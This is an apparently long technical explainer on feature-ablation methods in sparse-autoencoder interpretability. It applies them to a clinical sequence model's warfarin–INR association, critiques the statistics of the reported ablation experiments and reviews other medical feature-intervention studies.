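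The test blocked further drugs of the same class. In ordinary records, Feature 60 activates mostly on warfarin, but if the block covered all anticoagulants, its later activations in these futures may come mostly from generated INR results. The feature may also activate before the drug token, because the test requires only that the patient has not yet received warfarin. Earlier heparin entries and INR results can therefore activate it in both arms.

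Removing Feature 60 everywhere would lump all of these activations together. Researchers would learn more from removing it at one kind of position at a time, as in this invented example:

| Positions where Feature 60 is removed | DiD | ΔDiD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | |
| Warfarin token only | 0.050 | −0.002 |
| Generated INR results only | 0.042 | −0.010 |
| Both | 0.040 | −0.012 |

In this case, Feature 60 does little to raise the predicted INR in response to the warfarin token. It mainly carries a difference between the arms from one INR result to the next, and it might do the same for a high INR with any other cause. If removing it at the warfarin token produced nearly all of the −0.012, the name "warfarin identity" would fit its role in the prediction much better.

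### Subtracting one feature

To remove a feature, researchers have to edit the 384 numbers in the state at layer 6. The state is the sum of the SAE's reconstruction and its error:

h = b_dec + Σ_i z_i d_i + e

In this sum, z_i and d_i are the activation and direction of feature i, and e is the error.

Sainsbury and colleagues edit the state with a method they call delta-mode:

h′ = h + (W_dec(z ⊙ m) + b_dec) − (W_dec z + b_dec)

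Here m is a list with a 0 for each feature to be removed and a 1 for every other feature, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The first bracket is the reconstruction with the chosen features switched off, and the second is the ordinary reconstruction. The two copies of b_dec cancel, and so do the contributions of all features that stay on. If only feature j is switched off, what remains is

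h′ = h − z_j d_j

Delta-mode therefore subtracts the feature's own contribution and nothing else.

A simpler method replaces the whole state with the edited reconstruction:

h′ = ĥ − z_j d_j = h − e − z_j d_j

This also removes the error at every position, even where the feature is inactive. The earlier two-number example shows the difference. The state was (2, 2), Feature A contributed (2.24, 1.68), and the error was (−0.24, 0.32).

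| | Delta-mode | Replacing the state with the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| No feature removed | (2, 2) | (2.24, 1.68) |
| Feature A removed | (−0.24, 0.32) | (0, 0) |

Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend the edit in the first row, which removes nothing, as a check because it should have no effect. Delta-mode passes by construction, since it leaves the state exactly as it was when nothing is removed. In FlatASCEND, delta-mode reduced the noise in the measured effect from ±0.43 to ±0.005 in odds ratio units. The remaining noise presumably comes from another source, such as the random sampling of futures.

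Ablation sets the activation to zero in both arms, whereas the removal measurement in the worked example swaps in the comparator's activations in the warfarin arm. The two are the same if Feature 60 is inactive in the comparator arm. If its activation is instead 2 after warfarin and 0.5 after the comparator, ablation subtracts 2 in the warfarin arm and 0.5 in the comparator arm, while the swap subtracts 1.5 in the warfarin arm only. Both methods reduce the DiD equally if each unit of activation raises the INR by the same amount, but their results can differ if the effect levels off or starts only above some threshold.

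Pearl also distinguishes the natural direct effect from the controlled direct effect, which is the effect that remains when the intermediate variable is fixed at one chosen level for everyone. The two can differ. In Pearl's example, a patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the treatment works only with aspirin. The treatment does nothing if the patient's aspirin stays at the untreated level of zero, but it works if aspirin is fixed at a higher level. The DiD after ablation is a controlled direct effect with Feature 60 fixed at zero.

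### What the subtraction leaves in place

Besides the early copies at other positions, delta-mode leaves two things in the state that may carry information about warfarin.

One is the reconstruction error. At layer 6 of the MIMIC-IV model, the SAE explains 89.5% of the variance, leaving 10.5% in the error. Because variance measures squared length, the error is typically about a third as long as the state's deviation from its average (the square root of 0.105 is 0.32). A small part of that error would be enough to produce a shift of 0.052 quintiles.

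Delta-mode keeps the error in both arms, which is right for measuring the effect of Feature 60, but the error could then account for some of the remaining association. Researchers can test this by treating the error as another intermediate variable and swapping it between the arms. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe research on sparse feature circuits that includes the error as a separate component for a similar reason.

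A more accurate SAE would also help. On INSPECT, allowing 32 active features per position instead of 16 raised the explained variance from 84.8% to 93.9%, while doubling the dictionary to 6,144 features raised it only to 85.1%. Allowing more active features would reduce the error, but it could also spread the information about warfarin across more features, so removing one might have less effect.

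Other features are the second possible carrier. At a warfarin token, up to 15 features besides Feature 60 can be active, and some may represent anticoagulants in general or the kind of patient who receives warfarin. Inactive features can matter too. When delta-mode removes Feature A in the two-number example, the remaining state is (−0.24, 0.32). Encoding that state again gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 0.4, so B becomes the active feature. The original state already contained B's contribution, but B was inactive because the SAE in this example allows only one active feature.

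Because the features overlap, the subtraction can also remove too much. Suppose Feature 60 has an activation of 2 and its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with that of a heparin feature. Subtracting Feature 60 then moves the state by −0.6 along the heparin direction. If the later layers use that direction to predict INR, the measured effect of removing Feature 60 will include some of heparin's influence.

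### How later layers can compensate

Removing a feature can have little effect on a prediction even if the feature contributes a lot to it, because later layers compensate by producing a stronger signal than they would have with the feature in place. This differs from redundancy, in which a second copy of the signal was there all along.

Normalisation alone can offset part of the effect of removing a feature. FlatASCEND rescales its final state before comparing it with the token vectors. In a simplified version, the rescaling divides a state by its length, and the INR score is the sum of the two numbers in the result. A state of (3, 4) has a length of 5, so it becomes (0.6, 0.8), with a score of 1.4. Removing the 3 leaves (0, 4), which has a length of 4 and becomes (0, 1), with a score of 1.0. If the state were still divided by 5, the score would be 0.8. Rescaling therefore restores a third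 of the loss, even though no part of the network stores a backup of the missing signal.

Attention heads and feed-forward networks can compensate more specifically. For example, a head in layer 7 might add information about anticoagulants only when there is little of it at its position. The head would add almost nothing in an ordinary run and become active after the ablation, so looking for backup signals in the unedited network would not reveal it.

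Researchers can measure compensation by running the ablation twice. In the first run, they hold the outputs of layers 7 and 8 at their values from the unedited run, so that only the feature's own contribution to the final state disappears. In the second, they let both layers respond. If the INR prediction falls by 0.030 in the first run and by 0.012 in the second, the two layers compensated for 0.018. The drop in the first run is what Pearl calls a path-specific effect, an effect transmitted through a chosen set of paths. However, the first run also leaves out any useful processing of Feature 60 by those layers, so it can understate the feature's contribution.

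Someone who wants to delete Feature 60 to weaken the association needs the 0.012, because that is how much the prediction would change. Explaining how the model normally arrives at its prediction also requires the 0.030. An ablation with no effect would show that the model can do without the feature under these conditions, but Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against concluding that the feature is irrelevant.

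### States that the model never produces

Ablation can also produce an effect that is weak evidence about the model's ordinary computation. If the model never reaches the edited state by itself, training did not optimize the last two layers to handle it.

Removing a feature that truly carries the warfarin–INR association would shrink the DiD. A general disturbance could also shrink it by making the model less sensitive to which drug the patient received, so that the two arms become more alike. A smaller DiD is therefore weak evidence by itself that the feature carries the association, even though it is the predicted result.

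Lamsiyah and colleagues suggest replacing the activation with a value that occurs naturally, subtracting a different direction of the same length, or measuring outcomes that the edit should not affect. If removing Feature 60 weakens the association between steroids and glucose as much as the one between warfarin and INR, the edit has probably done general damage. Inserting the feature is also useful, because a general disturbance is less likely to raise the INR specifically after the comparator.

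Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability. An ablation supports a claim about its average effect on the inputs tested, but it doesn't establish that the behaviour arises only in the part removed.

### Dormant routes

An edit can produce exactly the right output by a route the model does not normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate this with a state of three numbers. In a warfarin version of their example, the state is (2, 0, 1) after warfarin and (0, 0, 0) after the comparator. The later layers add the second and third numbers to get the rise in predicted INR, which is 1 after warfarin and 0 after the comparator.

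The first number distinguishes the two drugs, but the later layers don't use it. The second could change the prediction, but it is always 0. The association passes only through the third number.

Now take a feature with the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the unused number with the dormant one. To insert the feature after the comparator, one copies the part of the warfarin state that lies along this direction:

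(0, 0, 0) + (1, 1, 0) = (1, 1, 0)

The predicted rise is 1 + 0 = 1, the same as after warfarin. But the third number, which normally raises the prediction, is still 0. The edit instead took a signal from the number that the later layers ignore and put some of it into the number that is normally dormant.

Removal fails in the same way. Subtracting the feature from the warfarin state gives

(2, 0, 1) − (1, 1, 0) = (1, −1, 1)

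and the predicted rise is −1 + 1 = 0. The third number is untouched, but the second has become −1 and cancels it. Removal and insertion both give an indirect effect of 1, the whole association, for a feature that has no part in producing it. Agreement between the two measurements is therefore no protection against this error.

The problem shows up when each number is tested separately. In the warfarin state, setting the first or second number to 0 leaves the prediction at 1, while setting the third to 0 removes the rise. The edited states in which the second number is 1 or −1 are also suspect, because it never takes those values in an ordinary run.

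The example follows an argument by Makelov and colleagues, who called the problem an interpretability illusion. They studied subspace patching, in which researchers copy the part of a state that lies along chosen directions from one run to another. Lin and Liu (2026) discuss the problem in *Position*, a paper on the assumptions behind causal claims. They describe a case in which patching an apparently correct direction produced the expected change in behaviour, but so did activating another direction at right angles to it. One assumption they list for such experiments is that there are no dormant parallel routes. None of the ten papers they audited had a section setting out its assumptions, although one person did the coding and the sample was not random.

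In a 2024 reply to Makelov and colleagues, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the proposed definition of an illusion can also cover explanations most people would accept, and that the illusions found in practice came from how the experiments trained and evaluated their directions. The two groups disagree mainly about how to recognise misleading directions and how often they occur. Neither group shows that a change in the output is enough to identify the route that produced it.

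An SAE has some protection that a search for effective directions lacks, because it learns its directions by reconstructing states that occur. In the three-number example, the second number never varies, so an SAE with one feature would learn the direction (2, 0, 1)/√5. This direction also includes the unused first number, but removing the feature gives (0, 0, 0) and inserting it gives (2, 0, 1). Both are ordinary states, so the indirect effect of 1 is correct.

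The protection is incomplete in a model like FlatASCEND. A part of the state dormant after warfarin may vary for other reasons, such as liver disease, and the directions of overlapping features can include some of that part. Feature 60's direction could therefore be partly sensitive to a route the model uses for other patients. If ablating the feature changed the INR prediction, researchers would still have to check whether the change came through the route the model normally uses for warfarin.

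## What the warfarin–INR experiment tested and found

FlatASCEND reports four experiments that removed groups of features from the model, repeated the warfarin–INR test, and measured how much the association changed. Each experiment used 200 patients and 200 simulated futures per arm. None targeted Feature 60.

The experiments differed in where and how the authors edited the internal state:

- At layer 6, they replaced the whole state with the SAE's reconstruction, with the chosen features switched off.
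- At layer 6, they used delta-mode, which subtracts only the chosen features' contributions.
- At "layer 9", they used delta-mode again. FlatASCEND has only eight layers, and layer 9 is the authors' name for the state after the last layer and the final normalisation, just before the model compares it with the token vectors.
- At layer 9, they also rescaled the chosen features instead of setting them to zero, which they call attenuation.

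The outcome of each experiment is the ΔDiD, the DiD with the features edited minus the DiD in the unedited model. A negative value means the association weakened. For comparison, the authors repeated each experiment with 10 to 20 random control sets, each the same size as the targeted set. Every set requires its own 80,000 simulated futures, so an experiment with 20 control sets takes about 1.76 million, including the targeted and unedited runs. This may be why the authors used so few control sets.

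### The targets were high-INR features

The experiment targeted features whose top token was LAB:INR:Q4 or LAB:INR:Q5, which represent the two highest fifths of INR results. This rule excludes feature 60 because its top token is warfarin.

Feature 60 could have appeared in a random control set at layer 6. If each set contained ten of the 3,072 features, the chance that at least one of the 20 sets included it would be about 6%. It could not have appeared in a control set at layer 9, because each layer has its own separately trained SAE and Feature 60 belongs to the one for layer 6.

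The warfarin–INR association links a drug token to a later INR result. Feature 60 responds mainly to the drug, and the targeted features respond to the result. Removing the targeted features therefore tests whether the model depends on them to generate high INR values, which it might generate for many reasons besides warfarin.

To illustrate the problem, suppose every generated INR result is in quintile 2 or quintile 5, and removing the high-INR features halves the share of each patient's results in quintile 5.

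| Comparison | Share in quintile 5 before | Gap in average quintile | Share in quintile 5 after | Gap in average quintile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin vs comparator | 22% vs 20% | 0.06 | 11% vs 10% | 0.03 |
| Liver disease vs no liver disease | 40% vs 20% | 0.60 | 20% vs 10% | 0.30 |
| Last INR high vs last INR normal | 60% vs 20% | 1.20 | 30% vs 10% | 0.60 |

Removing the high-INR features halves the warfarin association (ΔDiD = −0.03), although these features carry no information about warfarin. It also halves the other two associations, just as a thermometer that could not show more than 38 °C would make every illness seem to cause less fever. Linking these features to warfarin in particular would require showing that removing them weakens the warfarin association more than the others.

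The problem is most obvious at layer 9, the last layer, where an edit feeds directly into the token scores. Cho and colleagues found that removing single-token features late in a language model damaged the score of the feature's own token 13 to 30 times as much as removing them early, while early removals disrupted later layers more. If FlatASCEND behaves similarly, we would expect larger effects on INR at layer 9 than at layer 6, whatever the source of the association.

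A layer-9 edit may also miss the model's immediate response to warfarin. Take this stretch of a simulated future:

MED:ANTICOAGULANT:WARFARIN → LAB:INR:Q4 → LAB:INR:?

A feature that is active only on high INR results is inactive at the warfarin token. Removing it at layer 9 can't change the prediction made at that token, so the first INR result stays the same. If that result is high, the feature is active on it, and removing the feature can change the next result. The edit would then mainly weaken the tendency of one high INR to follow another. This could shrink the DiD, since the warfarin arm has slightly more high results to begin with. Some layer-9 features may also be active when the model is about to predict a high INR, and removing those could change the first result too.

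### The results

The table gives the four results in quintile units. The last column is the targeted effect minus the random mean.

| Experiment | Targeted ΔDiD | Random mean | Random range | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 6, reconstruction | +0.034 | +0.011 | −0.09 to +0.09 | +0.023 |
| Layer 6, delta-mode | −0.010 | +0.037 | −0.01 to +0.04 | −0.047 |
| Layer 9, delta-mode | −0.039 | −0.022 | −0.06 to +0.01 | −0.017 |
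| Layer 9, attenuation | −0.140 | −0.055 | −0.14 to +0.02 | −0.085 |

The targeted effect was 1.8 to 3.1 times the random mean in three of the four experiments. However, no targeted effect fell outside the range of the random ones, so the paper calls the results "suggestive but not formally significant".

"Three of four" overstates the result because it counts the reconstruction experiment. That experiment has the highest ratio (3.1), but removing the high-INR features strengthened the association instead of weakening it as predicted. Only the two layer-9 results are both larger than the random mean and in the predicted direction.

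The paper also describes one experiment as going against expectation, apparently delta-mode at layer 6, which its table marks "opposite". But the change in that experiment, −0.010, is small and in the predicted direction, and is opposite only to the random mean.

The ratio can mislead because positive and negative random effects cancel when averaged. If five control sets gave −0.09, −0.04, +0.01, +0.08 and +0.09, their mean would be only +0.010, and a targeted effect of +0.034 would look more than three times as large. But the average size of the five effects, ignoring their signs, would be 0.062, and the targeted effect is about half that. The random effects in the reconstruction experiment ranged from −0.09 to +0.09, so similar cancellation probably occurred there.

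After the random mean is subtracted, three of the four results are again in the authors' favour, but not the same three. Delta-mode at layer 6 now has the second-largest effect, at −0.047, nearly as large as the whole association of +0.052 that Sainsbury and colleagues reported.

This result depends heavily on an odd set of controls. Their mean is +0.037 and their maximum only about +0.04, so nearly all of the control sets must have strengthened the association by about 0.04. There is no obvious reason why removing random features should do that. One possibility is that the unedited DiD came out too low by chance. Every ΔDiD in an experiment presumably subtracts the same unedited DiD, so all the changes would then be too high by the same amount. But the shift seems rather large for chance alone, given the precision of the main warfarin test.

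The four experiments also did not all measure the same thing. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) argues that a causal claim about a network should specify both the inputs and the interventions it covers, since changing the intervention changes the claim. Replacing the entire state at layer 6 is a very different intervention from rescaling a few features at layer 9, so a count of how many experiments "worked" has no clear meaning.

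### An attenuation that can reverse a feature

The largest effect, −0.140, comes from the attenuation experiment. "Attenuation" suggests turning a feature down, but the authors multiplied each targeted feature's activation by

m = 1 − ασ

Here α sets the strength of the edit, and σ is a number specific to the feature, presumably the standard deviation of its activation. The experiment's label, "×5", suggests that α was 5. The table shows how an edit of that strength would affect a feature that normally adds 2 to the state along its direction.

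| σ | Multiplier m | New contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | +1 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −1 | −2 |
| 1.0 | −4 | −8 |

Only the first row is attenuation in the ordinary sense. The second is the same as ablation. For any σ above 0.2, the edit reverses the feature, so a feature that normally made a high INR more likely would make it less likely. At a σ of 1, this reversed effect would be four times as strong as the original effect.

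This could explain why the targeted effect was larger than the association itself. The results table gives only changes in the DiD, not its starting value. If that value was +0.052, as in the main test, the DiD after the targeted edit was −0.088. The model would then have generated lower INR values after warfarin than after the comparator. Removing a feature that carried the whole association and did nothing else would bring the DiD to about zero.

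With the same starting value, rescaling a random control set of features would have left an average DiD of −0.003, removing the entire association. Because the edit has this effect even on randomly chosen features, it is a poor way to find out which features matter.

However, the starting value may not have been +0.052, because the ablations probably ran on the 239-token version of FlatASCEND, while the main warfarin test may have used the 220-token version.

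### What 10 to 20 control sets can show

Even a very large targeted effect might not have been statistically significant in these experiments, because there were so few control sets. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, give the formula for this kind of test:

p = (b + 1) / (n + 1)

- n is the number of random control sets.
- b is the number of control sets with an effect at least as extreme as the targeted one.

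If there is nothing special about the targeted features, their effect is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 effects, where n is the number of control sets. It therefore has a 1 in n + 1 chance of being the most extreme. The smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/11, or 0.091, with 10 control sets and 1/21, or 0.048, with 20.

An experiment with 10 control sets therefore could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05, whatever effect the features had. An experiment with 20 sets could reach it only in a one-sided test, and only if the targeted effect beat every control. The paper reports all its p-values as two-sided. A common way to get a two-sided p-value is to double the one-sided value, which gives a minimum of 0.095 with 20 sets. Reaching 0.05 this way would require 39 sets. A one-sided test corrected for the four experiments would need 79 sets.

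No targeted effect fell outside the random range, so b was at least 1 in every experiment, and no one-sided p-value can be lower than 2/21, or 0.095. Delta-mode at layer 6 (−0.010) and attenuation at layer 9 (−0.140) may be near this limit, since both match the lower end of their random range after rounding. If exactly one control was as extreme as the targeted effect, the p-value is 0.095 with 20 random sets and 0.18 with 10.

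The "+ 1" in the formula matters because the common shortcut, dividing b by n, makes false positives more likely, as Phipson and Smyth show. With one control out of 20 as extreme as the target, the shortcut gives 0.05, which many researchers would report as significant.

More control sets would not help much if they were not comparable to the targeted set. The formula assumes they are comparable, but the random features were drawn uniformly from the whole dictionary. Only 16 of the 3,072 features can be active at any position, so the average feature is active at about 0.5% of positions. The high-INR features are active on INR results, which are the tokens that determine the outcome, so they could easily have a larger effect than random features just because of where they are active.

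Other researchers have used stricter controls. Cho and colleagues compared each single-token feature with a random one whose average activation was within a factor of two. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) used random sets that matched the targeted features in both how often and how strongly they were active. Removing nine features that help a language model infer a task from examples in its prompt cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%. Removing a matched random set instead left accuracy at 93.6% on average across 20 sets, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points. Twenty control sets can be enough when the effect is that large, but in FlatASCEND the targeted effects are about the same size as the spread of the random ones.

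### Whether 200 patients were enough

Each ablation experiment used 200 patients, compared with 500 in the main warfarin test. Sainsbury and colleagues describe 200 as too few for most of their comparisons. In a separate analysis of warfarin and INR, they obtained a p-value of 0.717 with 200 patients and 0.0002 with 1,500.

This is hard to square with the main result. The 95% confidence interval for 500 patients extends 0.014 quintiles on either side of +0.052, which implies a standard error of about 0.007. The standard error grows as the square root of the number of patients falls, so with 200 patients it would be

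0.007 × √(500 / 200) ≈ 0.011

An association of 0.052 would be between four and five standard errors from zero, so a test with 200 patients would almost always detect it. A p-value of 0.717 corresponds to an estimate less than half a standard error from zero.

The two analyses may have measured the outcome on different scales. For the 1,500 patients, Sainsbury and colleagues report a "mean risk difference" of +0.0049. If this were in quintiles, it would be less than a tenth of the main result and far outside the main result's confidence interval. It could instead be a difference in the probability of an outcome, such as a high INR result.

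The figures are consistent with each other on that reading. In a normal test, a p-value of 0.0002 puts the 1,500-patient estimate of 0.0049 about 3.7 standard errors from zero, so the standard error would be about 0.0013. With 200 patients, the standard error would be about 0.0036, and a true difference of 0.0049 would reach significance only about 27% of the time, so a p-value of 0.717 would be unsurprising.

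The same 200 patients can therefore be enough on one scale and far too few on another. The ablation results are changes in the DiD, which suggests they use the quintile scale, where precision is better. But a ΔDiD is harder to measure than a DiD because it compares two runs, each with its own error. If the errors are independent, the standard error rises to about 0.016. The true figure is probably lower because both runs use the same patients, which cancels some of the variation.

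On this estimate, the −0.010 change from delta-mode at layer 6 is less than one standard error from zero. The −0.039 change at layer 9 is more than two standard errors from zero, but it can't be attributed to the high-INR features because the random sets at layer 9 also weakened the association, by 0.022 on average.

### What delta-mode achieved

Delta-mode is useful even though the experiments were inconclusive. It reduced the noise floor 86-fold in odds ratio units by leaving the reconstruction error in place.

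At layer 6, the random effects covered a range of 0.18 quintiles with reconstruction and 0.05 with delta-mode. The range shrank by a factor of less than four, so the experiments did not become 86 times as precise. Random sampling of futures still adds noise, and randomly chosen features can have effects of their own.

The paper attributes the lack of significance partly to the quality of the SAE's reconstruction and partly to the small number of control sets. The small number of control sets is a convincing explanation. Reconstruction quality is a good explanation for the first experiment, but the other three experiments left the reconstruction error in the state. A better SAE might still help by separating the high-INR features more cleanly from others.

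### Why the null result leaves Feature 60's role open

These experiments don't show that the high-INR features play no part in the association. A p-value is calculated by assuming there is no effect, so a high one can't show that there is none. Halsey (2025) writes in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that around half of scientific papers mistakenly report a non-significant result as evidence of no effect.

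*Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) shows how much difference this can make. A large cancer biology replication project treated 15 effects as null results. In 11 cases, neither the original study nor its replication was significant, and the project counted these as successful replications. Pawel and colleagues then checked whether the data could rule out an effect of meaningful size. Even with a generous definition of "meaningful", the data from both studies did so in only four cases.

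Their method, an equivalence test, starts with choosing the smallest effect that would matter. One then calculates a 90% confidence interval and checks whether it excludes all effects that large or larger. For the warfarin association, 0.01 quintiles, about a fifth of the total, might be a reasonable choice.

Delta-mode at layer 6, the cleanest edit at Feature 60's own layer, produced an estimated change in the association of −0.010 quintiles, with a standard error of 0.016 and a 90% interval from −0.036 to +0.016. The interval includes both zero and a loss of about 70% of the 0.052 association, so the high-INR features could be responsible for none of the association or for most of it. With the same variation between patients, narrowing the interval to ±0.01 would take about 1,400 patients, and the estimate would still have to be almost exactly zero to pass the test.

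The experiments provide even less information about Feature 60 than about the high-INR features, because Feature 60's contribution stayed in the model unless a random set happened to include it. The null result is compatible with Feature 60 producing the whole association or none of it.

A significant result would not have shown whether feature 60 explains the association either. Even if removing the high-INR features had eliminated the association and removing matched random sets had left it intact, the signal that made the model generate high INR values after warfarin could have come from feature 60, another feature, or the reconstruction error.

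## Other medical features that have been tested by intervention

Researchers have also intervened on features of other medical models, in some cases with much clearer results than the warfarin–INR experiment. These models predict diagnosis codes, deaths, the urgency of a case or the answer to a question about an X-ray. Only one of the experiments below measured how much of a cause's effect on an output passes through a single feature, and in that experiment the cause was the wording of a question.

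### One feature and one diagnosis code

Hospitals record each patient's diagnoses as standard codes. In *Beyond Label Attention*, Wu, Wu and Sun (2024) studied a 110-million-parameter language model that predicts these codes from clinical notes. They trained SAEs on the vectors the model computes for each word or word piece. One feature was active only on words related to depression.

They then removed active features one at a time, using the same edit as delta-mode for a single feature. After each removal, they recorded how far the probability of the most likely code fell and how much the probabilities of all the other codes changed in total. Removing a good depression feature should lower the probability of a depressive disorder code but hardly affect that of a code such as postoperative wound infection.

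For comparison, the researchers removed whole tokens and, separately, components found by simpler statistical methods. Removing the SAE features from the tokens that the model's attention had highlighted gave the best balance, making the top code much less likely while changing the others little. Removing components found by independent component analysis, one of the simpler methods, had almost no effect on any code.

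The study also shows that a feature's activity on an apparently irrelevant token can matter to the output, which bears on Feature 60's related-token activations. When the model predicted a wound infection, its attention sometimes highlighted the word "and". The vector at "and" activated a feature for wounds that fail to heal, presumably because earlier layers had copied that information there from nearby words. For 91% of the highlighted filler words examined, the predicted code was among the ten that a strongly active feature influenced most.

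These experiments are good evidence that features respond to medical concepts and affect the matching codes, but Wu and colleagues did not change the notes. To measure how much of a depression diagnosis's effect on the code passes through the feature, they would have had to compare notes with and without the diagnosis, both before and after removing the feature.

### Suppressing documentation artefacts during training

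A model that uses hospital notes to predict deaths may learn from how the notes are written. Line breaks, list markers and the placeholders that replace patients' names can all correlate with the outcome in one hospital without reflecting a patient's health. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, tried to stop two models from using such patterns to predict whether a patient will die within 30 days of leaving hospital.

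A separate language model labelled each SAE feature three times, and the researchers treated a feature as an artefact only if all three labels agreed. They subtracted every artefact feature's contribution at one layer, then trained the later layers on the edited states.

In one configuration, this raised the AUROC from 0.832 to 0.858. The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. It rose significantly in four of the eight configurations in the main results. The area under the precision–recall curve, which is more sensitive to false alarms when an outcome is rare, did not improve significantly in any of the eight. This measure is important here because only about 4% of the patients died.

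The p-values also cover only part of the uncertainty. Mu and Chen calculated them by resampling the test patients but trained every model with the same random seed, so some of the differences could come from random variation in training.

Their most useful control suppressed an equal number of features related to mortality. This made the predictions worse, while suppressing artefact features made them better, so the result depended on which features they suppressed, not just how many. Suppressing a random set of features with similar activations would have been a stricter comparison. Deleting the visible artefacts from the notes also raised the AUROC to 0.855 in the same configuration, nearly as much as editing the features did.

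The later layers learned to work with the edited states, so this experiment, unlike an ablation, measures how well a model can predict deaths if it has to learn without certain features. If someone retrained FlatASCEND with Feature 60 suppressed and the warfarin–INR association returned, the retrained model would be producing it another way, but the original model could still have relied on Feature 60.

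Mu and Chen also used gradients to estimate how each remaining feature affected the finished model's predictions, and checked the estimates against the effects of actually removing features in 30 notes. The two methods ranked the features almost identically (a correlation of 0.976), but the sizes of the estimated effects were off by 38% on average.

Among these estimates, a feature for palliative care raised the predicted risk of death by 0.18 on the log-odds scale, as expected. A feature for a soft abdomen raised it by 0.21, even though a soft abdomen is a reassuring finding. Perhaps doctors record it more often in patients who are ill enough to need a full examination. A clearly labeled feature can therefore have a real effect on a prediction that is the opposite of what a doctor would expect, which makes it risky to read clinical meaning into the effect. FlatASCEND shows a similar mismatch,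 generating higher glucose after insulin.

### Medical features that are inactive when the model answers

Language models can give different advice about the same patient depending on whether they have to choose from a list. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 60 patient descriptions, asking how soon each patient should see a doctor. The models either answered freely or chose a letter from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department). The smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, gave an acceptable answer in 55.0% of cases with multiple choice and 71.7% with free text. Gemma 3 12B did better with multiple choice, at 81.7% compared with 71.7% with free text.

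In each model, the researchers picked three SAE features that responded selectively to medical text. These features nearly always reached their highest activation inside the patient's description, regardless of the format that followed. But all three were inactive in all 60 cases at the last token before the model chose a letter. In the two Gemma models, features that peaked on the multiple-choice instructions accounted for more than 91% of the direct contributions to the letters' scores.

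The experiment doesn't rule out that the medical features influenced the answer, because a direct contribution is only one way they could do so. Attention can also copy information from the patient's description to the last token, just as it can carry information from a warfarin token to an INR prediction several events later. Testing that route would have required removing the medical features from the description, which the researchers did not do. They describe their calculation as a linear projection, not a causal effect.

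Their own results suggest that information about urgency did reach the last token. They trained probes on the SAE features to recognise emergencies. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.95 in the patient's description in every model. At the last token, the AUROC was still about 0.87 in Gemma 3 4B and 0.8 or slightly more in the 12B model. Some other combination of features must therefore have represented urgency there.

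In the third model, Qwen3-8B, probes at the last token did no better than guessing, yet the model chose an acceptable letter in 75% of cases. Information about urgency probably reached the answer in a way the probes missed. The researchers examined layer 31 of 36, so later layers may have brought the information in. The information could also have been in the SAE's reconstruction error, which was about 34%.

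The study did intervene, but on features related to the answer format. Removing the three that best matched the difference between formats, or pushing the whole state in the opposite direction, changed at most two of the 60 answers in Gemma 3 4B. The removal was small, subtracting on average a vector about 0.4% as long as the state. Counting changed answers is also a coarse measure, since an edit can make one letter less likely without making another the most likely.

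Fraile Navarro and colleagues cite a similar result by Basu and colleagues, who tried to correct another Qwen model's triage errors with four kinds of intervention. None worked reliably, although the model's internal states contained far more accurate information than its answers did.

### A feature that carries part of the effect of wording

*PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) reports the experiment most like a mediation test. The study found that rewording a question could change the answer given by MedGemma 4B, a model that answers questions about medical images. For example, the model might answer yes when asked casually whether an X-ray shows an enlarged heart, but no when asked in formal clinical language.

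They traced part of this to Feature 3818 at layer 17, using an SAE trained on a general-purpose Gemma model. The feature responds to formal wording. Its activation was between 302 and 386 for questions of the form "Is there evidence of X?" and no more than 50 for "Can you see X?" They checked that it was not just detecting the word "evidence". A casual question containing that word gave an activation of 68, and "Is cardiomegaly present?", which doesn't contain it, gave 312. Feature 60's label lacks hard negatives of this kind.

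To measure the feature's effect, they collected 158 pairs of questions in which rewording had reversed the answer. They ran the reworded question but gave Feature 3818 the activation it had for the original:

h′ = h − (z_new − z_orig) d

- h is the model's internal state for the reworded question.
- z_new and z_orig are the feature's activations for the reworded and original questions.
- d is the feature's direction.

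This measures an indirect effect by removal, using the original question as the comparator. The outcome is the margin, the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no".

On average, the edit reversed 44.8% of the change in the margin, with a 95% confidence interval from 40.1% to 49.5%. It restored the original answer in only 23 of the 158 cases, or 15%. The two figures differ because an answer changes only when the margin crosses zero, as two invented cases show:

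| | Margin, original question | Margin, reworded question | Margin after reversing 45% of the change | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | +2 | −1 | +0.35 | Back to "yes" |
| Case B | +2 | −2 | −0.20 | Still "no" |

The feature accounts for the same share of the change in both cases, but counting only the answers would show an effect in Case A and none in Case B.

Sadanandan and Behzadan then set feature 3818 to zero for every question in a larger set. This reduced the proportion of questions with inconsistent answers from 15.6% to 10.8% and lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Removing an unrelated feature with a similar average activation left the proportion at 15.4%. Removing together the five other features whose activity best predicted a reversal reduced it only to 14.1%. The effect of removing feature 3818 was therefore much larger than one would expect from removing any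 strongly active or predictive feature.

The larger set came from the same collection of X-rays as the 158 pairs, so the researchers may have tested the feature partly on the cases that led them to it. A test on X-rays from a Spanish hospital is therefore more convincing, and it reduced the proportion of inconsistent answers from 42.4% to 33.8%.

In another control, the researchers made the same kind of edit in 158 pairs where rewording had not changed the answer, and the margin moved by only 0.03 on average. This control is weaker than it looks because the size of the edit is proportional to the change in the feature's activation. That change was probably smaller in these pairs, which would make the edit smaller too.

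The 44.8% is also not an exclusive share, because the features' effects overlap. Removing each of four other features whose activations changed a lot with rewording reduced the number of inconsistent answers by at least 18%. These separate reductions and the 31% for Feature 3818 add up to more than 100%. The 44.8% may not apply to rewording in general, since the answer had reversed in all 158 pairs.

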